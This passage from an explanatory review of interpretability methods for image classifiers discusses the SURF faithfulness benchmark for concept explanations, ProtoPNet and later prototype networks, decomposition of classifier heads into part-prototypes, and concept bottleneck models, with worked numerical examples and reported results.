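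ConceptSHAP's measure also ignores the importances. It rebuilds the representation by training an extra network with about a million parameters. A network that large could in principle extract information from random concepts even if no reader could use it. That may be why the random explanation got the best score, but the training also seems to have been unreliable. It failed on the perfect explanation, and a version trained with a different loss had an error of 0.883 in all three cases.

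The check also shows why it isn't enough to count how often the surrogate picks the same top class as the network. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still did so for 97.5% of images, although its probabilities were badly wrong.

### The results for seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, using five concepts per class and a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 categories. Three of the methods were CRAFT, ICE and a sparse autoencoder. The other four were ConceptSHAP, CDISCO, MCD and HU-MCD. ConceptSHAP searches for concepts that are sufficient to recover the network's predictions. CDISCO uses another matrix factorisation, singular value decomposition. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept as a subspace with several dimensions instead of a single direction.

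| Explanation | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Everything random | 0.883 | 1.3% |

They judged none of the seven methods faithful. The sparse autoencoder was the best, but its estimates put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. It also had the lowest error on two other networks, InceptionV3 (0.226) and VGG11 (0.567). For a network that estimates people's ages, the output calculated from the autoencoder's concepts was off by 3.67 years on average. The network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years.

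Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by their reconstruction error, the difference between the original representation and the rebuilt one. Kumar and Ahuja object that this doesn't measure the error in the output. In the zebra classifier, for example, if an autoencoder turns the pooled vector (1, 1) into (1.1, 0.7), the zebra logit is still 3·1.1 + 0.7 = 4, but the horse logit falls from 1 to −1.1 + 2·0.7 = 0.3.

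### Is the test too severe?

A defender of concept methods could reply that five concepts per class are very few. ICE normally uses 10, while ACE and CRAFT use 25. The sparse autoencoder's dictionary had 505 directions for a representation with 2,048 channels, but such dictionaries often have more directions than channels.

For most of the methods, adding more concepts helps little. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only marginally or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and they soon levelled off. Explanations with more concepts would also be harder for people to use. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of 125 people, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts and 56.8%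 when it used 32.

The linear form of the surrogate isn't unfair in itself, since the head it imitates is linear. The perfect explanation scored zero with only one concept per class, but its concept for "zebra" is whatever raises the zebra logit, and no one could learn anything from that. SURF measures only faithfulness, and Kumar and Ahuja say researchers should use it with a test of interpretability.

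A better reason to call the test severe is that the surrogate uses importances as weights. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which were never meant to add up to a logit. A wrong scale alone can produce a large error. If a surrogate gave "zebra" a logit of 0.4 and "horse" 0.1, instead of 4 and 1, the probability of "zebra" would be 57% instead of 95%, an error of 0.38, even though the order and ratio of the logits were right. CRAFT's surrogate agreed with the network on the top class 90.6% of the time but had nearly the same error as random concepts, so scale is probably part of its problem. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances from the head's own weights, which put them on the right scale, and both methods did better.

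Scale can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't affect the order of the classes, and the correlation between CRAFT's ranking of all 101 classes and the network's was only 0.068. Kumar and Ahuja think this is because CRAFT finds the concepts for each class only in images of that class, so they don't suit other images. The low correlation matters if a reader wants to know why the network chose one class over another, but less if the reader only wants to know which concepts were involved in a "shovel" prediction, which is all that Fel and colleagues claim in their example. A fairer test of that claim would use only images that the network assigns to the class and allow one adjustable scale factor.

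The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that a reader can't calculate the network's output from the concepts and importances these methods display, but much weaker evidence that the network doesn't use those concepts. It also covers only the final layer, after which the network is linear. SURF doesn't apply to earlier layers, so the benchmark doesn't show how faithful concept explanations are there.

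## Prototype methods: explaining by comparison with training images

A prototype network produces its explanation as part of calculating the output, unlike the post hoc methods in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark. It stores vectors from training images, compares a new image with each vector, and adds up the results to get the logits.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, one of the two prototype networks in the HIVE study. Rudin, the critic of saliency maps, is a co-author. ProtoPNet's explanations have the form "this part of the image looks like that part of a training image".

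### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

ProtoPNet goes through five steps:

1. The encoder turns the photograph into a feature map, with one vector at each position.
2. The network calculates the squared distance d² between each of these vectors and each prototype, by squaring the difference in every channel and adding up the squares.
3. It converts each squared distance into a similarity, s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), which is high when the distance is small.
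4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity on the grid. This is max pooling.
5. A linear head multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get the logits.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) sets it to 10⁻⁶ in a later network of this type. With that value, a perfect match (d² = 0) has a similarity of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, while a squared distance of 1 gives log 2, or about 0.69. The choice of ε matters only for near-perfect matches. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the similarity of a perfect match would fall to about 9.2, while a squared distance of 1 would still give about 0.69.

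Suppose a prototype for "zebra" has the value 3 for stripes and 0 for grass. For the zebra photograph, the similarities are:

| Position | Stripes, grass | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4, 0) | 1 | 0.69 |
| Top right | (0, 0) | 9 | 0.11 |
| Each bottom position | (0, 2) | 13 | 0.07 |

Only the 0.69 reaches the head.

The first of three training stages updates the encoder and the prototypes together, while keeping the head's weights fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. Training penalises classification errors, images with no patch near a prototype of their own class, and images with a patch near a prototype of another class.

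The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from the training images of the same class, so the prototype is exactly what the encoder produces for one patch of one photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, predictions that were correct by a wide enough margin stay the same. The last stage trains the head and pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, so the network relies less on arguments such as "it is this species because it isn't that one".

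To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the training photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. In one example, ProtoPNet correctly classified a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matched a prototype of a red-bellied woodpecker's head with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matched a wing prototype with a similarity of 4.392. Under the formula, these similarities correspond to squared distances of only about 0.0015 and 0.013.

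Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. On cropped photographs, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same encoders, and it was more accurate with two of the six encoders. Carmichael and colleagues found that the published code used accuracy on the test images to decide when to stop training, so ProtoPNet's reported accuracy may be slightly too high.

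The weighted similarities add up exactly to the logit, so they explain it completely and show how the comparisons combine to produce it. *This Looks Better than That* (2024), which presents an improved ProtoPNet, calls such explanations faithful and argues that people can audit every part of them as a visible comparison followed by simple arithmetic. People can audit the arithmetic, but the comparison is harder to audit because the reader sees two pieces of photographs rather than the two vectors the network compares.

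### A point instead of a direction

A concept vector is a direction that many inputs can share to different degrees, whereas a prototype explanation justifies a prediction by showing that part of an input lies near a particular point, the prototype. Suppose the concept vector for "striped" is (1, 0) and the zebra prototype is (3, 0). A position with the values (4, 0) has more of the concept than one with (3, 0), but its similarity to the prototype is 0.69, compared with 13.8 for (3, 0). Adding an unrelated property also lowers the similarity, so a position with the same stripes and a little grass, (3, 1), scores 0.69 as well.

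ProtoPNet uses the same prototypes and weights for every photograph, so it isn't purely local. But a list of prototypes shows what the network compares images with, not which property makes an image similar to a prototype.

The displayed patches don't show which feature a prototype matches. In one hypothetical network, the encoder has a single channel for "red", and in another it has a single channel for "striped". Both networks have a prototype from the same training photograph of a red striped scarf, stored as the value 1. For a new photograph of a red striped scarf, both calculate d² = 0 and a similarity of 13.8, and both display the same two patches. If someone recolours the new scarf grey but keeps the stripes, the similarity falls to 0.69 in the first network and stays at 13.8 in the second. A reader couldn't have predicted this difference from the patches, just as they couldn't have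 distinguished models A and B by their saliency maps.

Something similar may have happened when ProtoPNet mistook a Wilson's warbler for a prothonotary warbler, giving the wrong species 18.698 points and the right one 15.979. According to the explanation, the bird's head resembled a prothonotary warbler's head more than a Wilson's warbler's, but the explanation doesn't show why. Colour is a plausible reason, since both species have a lot of yellow plumage, but the shape of the head or the lighting could also have caused the match.

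*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to supply the missing reason by measuring how much each prototype in a trained ProtoPNet depends on hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation. This test should distinguish the two scarf networks, because only one responds to a change of colour. It can't reveal a dependence on any property other than these five.

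### Noise and compression

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested both directions on the bird photographs.

In the first experiment, the researchers looked for patches that the network treated as similar but a person would not. They took correctly classified photographs and calculated noise that would move a prototype's match to a different part of the image. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to see. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph and the stomach in the noisy one. In the examples shown, the network still classified the noisy photographs correctly.

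They then tried this on 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. They counted an attempt as successful if at least one of the five matches could be moved, a fairly lenient criterion. The success rate was 99.5% with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Adversarial training reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

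This experiment has little bearing on everyday use, since such noise must be designed for a particular network and also fools ordinary classifiers. The second experiment is more worrying because it tests a flaw that a real data set could have by accident, if the pictures of different classes came from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks in an image, to the photographs of 100 of the 200 species. They trained ProtoPNet on these photographs and tested it both with the same compression and without any. They also trained a second set of networks with compression applied at random to half of the images, regardless of species.

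| Encoder | Half the species compressed in training: tested with compression | Same networks: tested without | Random compression in training: tested with compression | Same networks: tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19% | 44.75% | 74.70% | 76.32% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14% | 46.12% | 76.58% | 77.70% |
| VGG-19 | 81.08% | 49.60% | 74.59% | 76.30% |

In both tests, "with compression" means that only the photographs of the original 100 species are compressed. The other half of the test images are the same in both versions, so the whole drop comes from the original 100 species. If both halves started at about 80% accuracy, ResNet-18's accuracy on those species fell to roughly 9% without compression.

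The networks had learned to recognise compression marks, but their explanations showed heads and wings. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from a photograph, its similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although a person would hardly notice the difference. They show this drop only for selected examples and don't report an average, so the accuracies are better evidence of how much the marks mattered. Random compression made the similarities more stable but didn't completely solve the problem.

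A saliency map would probably have failed here too, because the marks cover the whole photograph. But the prototype explanation gives a specific, believable reason, a matching wing, so a reader has less cause to look for another.

### Where the match is

Prototype explanations are also meant to show where the matching part is. ProtoPNet enlarges its grid of similarities, as class activation mapping does, and marks the top 5% of values with a rectangle. As with class activation mapping, a vector may depend on more than the matching patch. Carmichael and colleagues calculated how much of the image each vector could depend on. For most of the encoders in earlier prototype networks, it was the whole image. The lowest average was about 70%, for VGG19.

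These percentages are upper limits. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that pixels near the centre of such an area usually matter more than those at its edge, so a small rectangle may be less misleading than a figure of 100% suggests. Still, ProtoPNet does not guarantee that a vector displayed as a wing contains information only about the wing.

Their own network, PixPNet, restricts how much of the image each vector can depend on. In classifying photographs of 196 car models, a version with a VGG16 encoder was 84.94% accurate when each vector depended on an average of 52.5% of the image. Cutting the encoder at an earlier stage reduced the area to 15.8% and the accuracy to 80.05%, though part of that loss may come from the shallower encoder rather than the smaller area. The smaller area is still more of the photograph than a headlight would usually cover.

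Max pooling causes another mismatch between the displayed map and the calculation. Suppose a photograph contains two zebras, whose similarities to the prototype are 0.69 and 0.60. A heatmap of the similarities highlights both animals, but the second doesn't affect the logit. Tan and colleagues therefore say that the heatmaps of earlier prototype networks violate completeness. The maps also violate sensitivity, which requires a score of zero for anything the prediction doesn't depend on.

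This problem comes partly from the display, because a map that marked only the best-matching position would avoid it. Some later networks change the calculation instead. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023), which applies ProtoPNet to malignant and benign cases, averages the best-matching 5% of positions. On a 14×14 grid, that would be about 10 of the 196 positions.

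### Do prototypes match the same part each time?

People can check whether a prototype keeps matching the same kind of thing, though they have no list of correct prototypes to compare it with. In some encouraging examples from Chen and colleagues, the training and test patches nearest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They also found prototypes that represented green backgrounds, and could remove many of these prototypes automatically.

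*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) turned this kind of check into two scores. Consistency is the percentage of prototypes that match the same body part in different bird photographs, according to points people marked on the birds. Stability is the percentage that match the same place in a photograph with and without added noise. With a ResNet34 encoder, Tan and colleagues report a consistency of only 15.1% for ProtoPNet and 10.0% for ProtoTree, compared with 52.9% for the network they proposed.

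The low scores are strong evidence against reading a ProtoPNet prototype as "the head" or "the wing". A high score would be weaker evidence for that reading, because consistency measures location. A prototype that always matches the head could depend on the head's colour in every photograph, or on its colour in some and its shape in others. *Interpretable Image Classification* (2025) adds a comprehensiveness score based on annotations of 15 body parts and outlines of the birds. These annotations also describe parts, not the properties that a network uses to match them.

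A prototype can also mix two things. *PIP Net Patch Based Intuitive Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) gives the example of cartoons in which two children are happy when there is a sun or a dog. A person would expect separate prototypes for the sun and the dog. But ProtoPNet's training encourages all images of a class to match the same prototypes, so the encoder may learn to give suns and dogs similar vectors. The network could then classify every cartoon correctly but give explanations that wrongly present dogs as looking like suns.

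*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents a method for finding and splitting prototypes that mix several concepts. The method collects the patches that strongly match a prototype and links any two whose vectors are more similar than a chosen threshold. It then finds groups in which every patch is linked to every other. If the patches form separate groups, for example suns and dogs, each group can become a separate concept. Because the method compares vectors rather than pixels, it could miss a mixture if the vectors for suns and dogs were too similar.

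### Showing more than one patch

An obvious remedy is to show several patches for each prototype. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) replaces the point with a ball, an area of representation space with a centre c and a size r. Its similarity follows ProtoPNet's formula up to the edge of the ball and is constant inside it:

s = max over positions of min( log((‖z − c‖² + 1)/(‖z − c‖² + ε)), log((r + 1)/(r + ε)) )

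Here z is the vector at a position of the feature map, and ‖z − c‖² is its squared distance from the centre. If r is 0.5, the limit is log 3, or 1.10. Patches with squared distances of 0.1 and 0.4 would otherwise score 2.40 and 1.25, but both now score 1.10. A patch at a squared distance of 1 still scores 0.69. The network scores every patch inside the ball equally, so it can display any of them as an example.

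For the scarf, a ball containing a red striped scarf, a plain red mitten and a red door would strongly suggest that the prototype stands for red. If everything in the ball were both red and striped, the extra patches would not show which one the prototype stands for. TCAV has the same problem with a poorly chosen collection of images, and it may be worse for prototypes, because patches from a single species tend to share their colour, texture and shape.

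Another approach is to turn a prototype back into an image. An earlier network by Li and colleagues did this with a decoder, a second network that produces pictures from vectors. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures of birds, and they displayed training patches instead. An invertible encoder, which can be run in reverse without losing information, would not need a decoder. It would also rule out the extreme case in the scarf example, where an encoder keeps the colour and discards everything else. But the resulting picture would still show colour, shape and texture together, and two images with nearby representations could still differ in ways that matter to people.

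### Splitting the head of a trained network

ProtoPNet requires training a new network, and accuracy can drop on larger problems. When Tan and colleagues ran ProtoPNet's code on ImageNet with a ResNet34 encoder, it reached 65.5% accuracy, almost 10 percentage points below the ordinary network. Two other prototype networks ran out of memory. Tan and colleagues therefore leave the trained network as it is and divide its head into parts.

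They write v, the head's list of weights for one class, as a sum of a few vectors that they call part-prototypes:

v = p̃₁ + p̃₂ + … + p̃ₖ

The class activation map multiplies the feature map by v. Multiplying it by each part separately gives k maps, one perhaps for a bird's head and another for its wing. The maps add up to the original one, and their averages add up to the logit, so the explanation is complete. Finding suitable parts takes three steps:

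1. Apply non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT also uses, to the feature maps of images from the class. This gives k initial prototypes, p₁ to pₖ.
2. Find the scale factors α₁ to αₖ that bring α₁p₁ + … + αₖpₖ as close as possible to v. The difference that remains is the residual, R.
3. Divide R into k pieces, r₁ to rₖ, and add one piece to each scaled prototype, so that p̃ᵢ = αᵢpᵢ + rᵢ.

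The last step is necessary because a few prototypes can't reproduce an arbitrary vector of 512 weights, the number in ResNet34. To keep the prototypes recognisable, Tan and colleagues choose the pieces so that the heatmap of each rᵢ looks as similar as possible to that of pᵢ.

Suppose a zebra classifier has channels for stripes, grass and sky, and its weights for "zebra" are (3, 2, −1). The factorisation finds two prototypes, stripes (1, 0, 0) and open landscape (0, 1, 1). The best scale factors are 3 and 0.5. Adding the scaled prototypes gives (3, 0.5, 0.5), so the residual is (0, 1.5, −1.5).

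| Photograph | Pooled values for stripes, grass, sky | Zebra logit | From the scaled prototypes | From the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grass | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Zebra against the sky | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

The scaled prototypes give both photographs the same score, so the residual accounts for the entire difference. Adding the whole residual to the landscape prototype changes it to (0, 2, −1). This makes the sum exact, but "landscape" no longer describes the prototype well, because grass now raises the zebra score and sky lowers it.

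Tan and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet before and after adding the residual. They used ResNet34, ViT-Base (a vision transformer), and a smaller network called CoC-Tiny.

| Prototypes per class | ResNet34 | ViT-Base | CoC-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, initial | 16.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| 5, initial | 20.4% | 52.1% | 49.3% |
| 10, initial | 28.4% | 54.8% | 54.3% |
| 3, 5 or 10, with the residual | 75.1% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

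The 75.1% accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes explain the network. The parts add up to v by construction, so the accuracy has to equal that of the original network. Even three random vectors would give the same result with a suitable residual. This is also why the number of prototypes doesn't affect the last row.

The more informative figure, 16.4%, is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the initial prototypes contain a lot of information about the classes. But they are far from enough to reproduce ResNet34's decisions, and most of the network's accuracy returns only with the part of the head that the factorisation left out.

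The ratio 16.4/75.1, about a fifth, doesn't measure how much of the network the readable parts explain. Accuracy depends on which of 1,000 logits is the highest, so small errors in the logits can cause many wrong answers. Scale could also have lowered the figure, as it probably did for CRAFT in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark. Tan and colleagues label these results "initial prototypes" and don't specify whether they had applied the scale factors. A table of the logit errors with and without scaling would distinguish between these two explanations.

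Another, more basic reason to expect a gap is that the factorisation looks for patterns that recur in images of one class, such as the legs and fur of sled dogs, and these may not be distinctive. The head also needs weights that distinguish sled dogs from other dogs. Tan and colleagues say that the residual gives the prototypes their power to discriminate between classes, so it may be the most important part for someone who wants to know why the network chose one breed over another.

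The prototypes still match sensible places after the residual is included. On the bird photographs, with three prototypes per species and a ResNet34 encoder, they had a consistency of 62.3% and a stability of 79.5%, both higher than the earlier networks' scores. With five or ten prototypes per species, adding the residual improved the scores, while dividing it in proportion to the scale factors made them much worse. But these scores measure only where a prototype matches. In the zebra example, the landscape prototype could still respond to the background in every photograph after the residual had reversed the effect of the sky.

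The search for a good division of the residual may also be incomplete. With three prototypes and 512 channels, there are 1,024 numbers to choose, and Tan and colleagues stop the search after at most 100 steps. A more thorough search might preserve the prototypes better, but it would not shrink the residual, which depends only on the initial prototypes and the head.

Tan and colleagues used such a decomposition to examine why a network misclassified a picture of an oboe. They interpreted the three prototypes for the wrong class as background, a long thin pipe and a trigger. When they set the contribution of the "pipe" to zero, the network's answer changed to "oboe". This confirms that the component affected the decision, but not that "pipe" is the right name for it, because the component includes its share of the residual. An explanation could avoid this ambiguity by reporting the two shares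 separately. For the zebra on grass, the landscape part added 0.5 through the original prototype and 1.5 through the residual.

### Between prototypes and concepts

Tan and colleagues' vectors are more like concept vectors than like ProtoPNet's prototypes. They come from a factorisation of many images, and none has to equal the vector of a particular training patch. The network multiplies them by the feature map instead of measuring distances, so a stronger pattern always contributes more. But as in ProtoPNet, the explanation consists of a few parts whose contributions add up to the logit.

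*This Looks Like Those* stays closer to ProtoPNet but calls its balls "prototypical concepts". Like a concept, a ball covers a range of inputs. The examples inside it play the same role as the image crops people use to name a direction in CRAFT.

The geometric difference can disappear even when a network keeps ProtoPNet's design. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues say that prototype networks are hard to train and contain too many prototypes for people to comprehend. The networks in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, for example, had 2,000 prototypes, 10 for each of 200 bird species. Moffett and colleagues replace ProtoPNet's distance with a similarity based on the angle between two vectors, and report that training becomes much less sensitive to its settings.

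The change also makes the zebra prototype, (3, 0), work as a concept vector for "striped" that comes with a photograph. The vector (4, 0) was a poor match for it by distance, with a similarity of 0.69, but is a perfect match by angle because both vectors point in the same direction. A position with some grass, (3, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.95, and one with only grass has 0. The photograph may help people name the direction, but they would still need to see other images that match it to check the name.

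## Why most methods leave part of the model unexplained

The classifier applies a head h to the output of an encoder g, and this structure limits interpretability methods in two ways. Class activation maps, concept vectors and prototype comparisons start from the encoder's output and don't explain how the encoder produced it. Gradients, LRP and perturbation reach the pixels, but their maps have one number for each location.

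An explanation of the head h describes what h does with the numbers that the encoder g returns, and it would be just as true if the numbers came from somewhere else. If a person looked at the zebra photograph and typed in 1 for stripes and 1 for grass, h would still compute 3·1 + 1·1 = 4. So an explanation of h can't show how g found the stripes.

Attributing h(g(x)) to pixels covers both functions but leaves out the representation between them. Suppose an engineer rewrites the zebra classifier so that its encoder returns u = stripes + grass and v = stripes − grass instead of stripes and grass. If the head's "zebra" weights change from 3 and 1 to 2 and 1, the logit stays the same, because 2u + v = 3·stripes + grass. Both versions give the same logit for every image, so they have the same gradients, integrated gradients and drop in score from covering a patch. None of these maps could show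 that only the original has a channel for stripes.

This rewrite is mild, since stripes still correspond to a direction in the new space. If the head had several layers, an engineer could scramble the representation far more thoroughly and still undo the scrambling.

### Why explanations stop near the output

The output of a linear head is an exact sum of separate contributions. In the zebra classifier, stripes add 3 to the logit whether or not the photograph contains grass. A deep encoder doesn't split this way, because the effect of one value inside it usually depends on others. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1) from two edge detectors that both have the value 1, so its output is 1. Setting either a or b to 0 lowers the output to 0, so the two effects add up to 2 instead of 1. An attribution method needs a rule for dividing the credit between a and b, and an encoder has many layers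 of such units.

Even networks with built-in explanations tend to work this way. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe many of them with one formula:

f(x) = Σ α_i(x)·x_i + φ₀

The x_i are features, the α_i are their importances and φ₀ is a constant. For images, the features are usually a small set of feature maps that a separate function, the encoder, extracts from the pixels. The formula leaves the encoder unexplained, and extending the importances back to the pixels often requires approximations. B-cos networks and FaCT, covered in the next section, are among the few attempts to make the encoder split into a sum as well.

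A readable explanation also has to be short, and even a full explanation of a linear head can be too long. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) studَied a network that identifies birds from named attributes. For one photograph of a Baltimore oriole, 38 attributes contributed to the answer. The top three were white upperparts (6.04%), yellow as the main colour (5.83%) and a multicoloured tail (5.39%), which together made up only 17% of the total contribution. The encoder below that head had 13 convolutional layers, and explaining them in the same detail would take far longer.

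Explanations are also easiest to check near the output. People can label whether a bird has a red wing, but nobody knows what a filter in the fifth layer should return. Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark of concept methods covers only the final layer because its calculation requires a linear head.

Convenience probably matters too. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey of work on concepts in neural networks, notes that researchers often take the lower part of a concept-based model from a ready-made network and add a linear layer that turns its features into concepts. This saves a lot of training, but the researchers start with an encoder they don't understand.

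### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models are a good test of the argument because they are designed to supply the missing "what". In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied networks that first predict concepts chosen by people and then compute the answer from those predictions alone. They write the model as f(g(x)), where g is the whole computation from pixels to concepts and f is the step from concepts to the answer.

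To build such a model, they resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match human labels. One of their networks graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts from radiology, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, with a single linear layer as f.

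They compared three ways of training. An independent model learns f from the true concept values. A sequential model learns g first and then trains f on g's predictions. A joint model learns both parts at once by minimising

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and graded knees slightly better than the ordinary network did. About 3% of its concept predictions for birds were wrong. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find the same concepts in an ordinary network, much as TCAV does, the error was 9.3%.

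People can also correct the concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artifact in the image, she can change that value and f will recalculate the grade. In a simulation that used the labels as corrections, fixing two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

The names of the model's units seem to show their content, and in the bird network the weights of f seem to show how the concepts are combined. The name "wing colour" is right only if the unit responds to the colour of the wing. Training makes the unit's output match the labels but doesn't restrict which part of the image g uses.

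### Do the concepts come from the right place?

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) presents saliency maps for individual concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird in both a joint and an independent model. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods tested highlighted the leg.

Furby and colleagues found the same with LRP in four bird models. The relevance for a single concept generally spread over the whole bird, and the eyes often stood out. The highest point of each map was on average about 100 pixels from the correct body part, in images 299 pixels wide. With integrated gradients, the average distance was about a third larger.

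Saliency maps can be wrong about location, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) used a test that doesn't need saliency maps. They hid part of an image behind a black patch and measured how much a concept prediction changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a network predicts tail colour from the tail, hiding the tail should change the prediction much more than hiding another part.

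| Images | Change when the relevant part is hidden | Change when an unrelated part is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, with concept labels from a language model and CLIP | 0.053 | 0.052 |

For birds, the network's predictions hardly depended on which part was hidden. In one photograph, covering the tail didn't change the predicted tail colour. Raman and colleagues conclude that the network predicts tail colour from the head or body.

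The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. Any one bird lacks most of the 112 attributes, and a prediction of "absent" may stay the same whatever is hidden, which would lower both averages. A black patch may also disturb every prediction a little. But Raman and colleagues got similar results when they filled the patch with an average colour, and the results for the shapes show that the test can detect a network that uses the right part of the image.

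### Predicting a red wing from the species

The bird labels make it easy for an encoder to take a shortcut. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". All training photographs of a species then have the same 112 labels. An encoder that recognised each species by its head could match all 112, including "red wing", without using the wing.

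Such an encoder would also reproduce the errors in the table. Furby and colleagues point out that male and female mallards look different but have the same labels. High accuracy on these labels therefore does not prove that a network has recognised what is visible in the photograph.

A network doesn't have to recognise the species to take such a shortcut. Raman and colleagues prove that a few correlated concepts are enough. Suppose a network already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s different clues among them each imply a red wing, or its absence, with probability at least 1 − α. If each clue occurs in at least a share β of the images, some predictor that uses only these clues has an error of at most

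α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that none of the clues occurs, if they occur independently. With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 4, the limit is 0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.1125. A predictor could therefore be right about red wings at least 88% of the time without using the wing.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The results for shapes in the table support the idea that correlation is the cause. Each position in those images held a triangle or a square, independently of the others, so one shape couldn't be used to predict another. Hiding the relevant shape had almost ten times the effect of hiding an unrelated one. Even so, Raman and colleagues could completely reverse this network's concept predictions with specially designed changes to other parts of the image.

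In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested whether better data would solve the problem. They generated pictures of three playing cards, with a concept for each card, and used LRP to see which card a prediction depended on. When the cards appeared in many different combinations, 70–80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. For an ordinary network without concept training, the figure was only 30–40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

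In another version, some cards, such as the two and four of hearts, always appeared together. The network predicted these concepts almost perfectly, but for most concepts the relevance no longer fell mainly on the right card. Nothing in the training data distinguished "two of hearts" from "four of hearts".

The results for real chest X-rays were weaker. For the best concepts, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside regions that radiologists had outlined. The relevance maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the two methods that clearly failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, so they are poor evidence either way. The playing cards show that varied data can help, but birds' features, such as red wings and hooked bills, occur only in the combinations found in nature.

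A concept's exact value can also carry extra information. Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee models with only one of the ten concepts. The joint models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, while models that used the true value of the same concept had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The unit must have contained information about the grade that wasn't in the concept. For example, the values 1.9 and 2.1 could both stand for level 2 of a concept but lead f to predict different grades.

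Independent and sequential models mostly avoided this, because they learn their concepts without reference to the grade. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes adding a training step that predicts each internal value from its concept, which discourages the value from containing anything else. But this wouldn't stop a network from inferring a concept from the wrong part of the image. A unit that returned exactly 1 for every red-winged species would pass, even if g had used only the head.

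### Computing concepts region by region

Two recent designs try to tie each concept to a place. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, introduced SALF-CBM, which keeps a grid of positions instead of pooling the features before it computes concepts. Building it takes four steps:

1. A language model lists visual concepts for each class. ImageNet gets 4,741 concepts after filtering.
2. On each training image, the researchers draw a red circle at each position of a 7×7 grid, one at a time. CLIP, the network that compares pictures with text, scores how well each concept fits the circled region.
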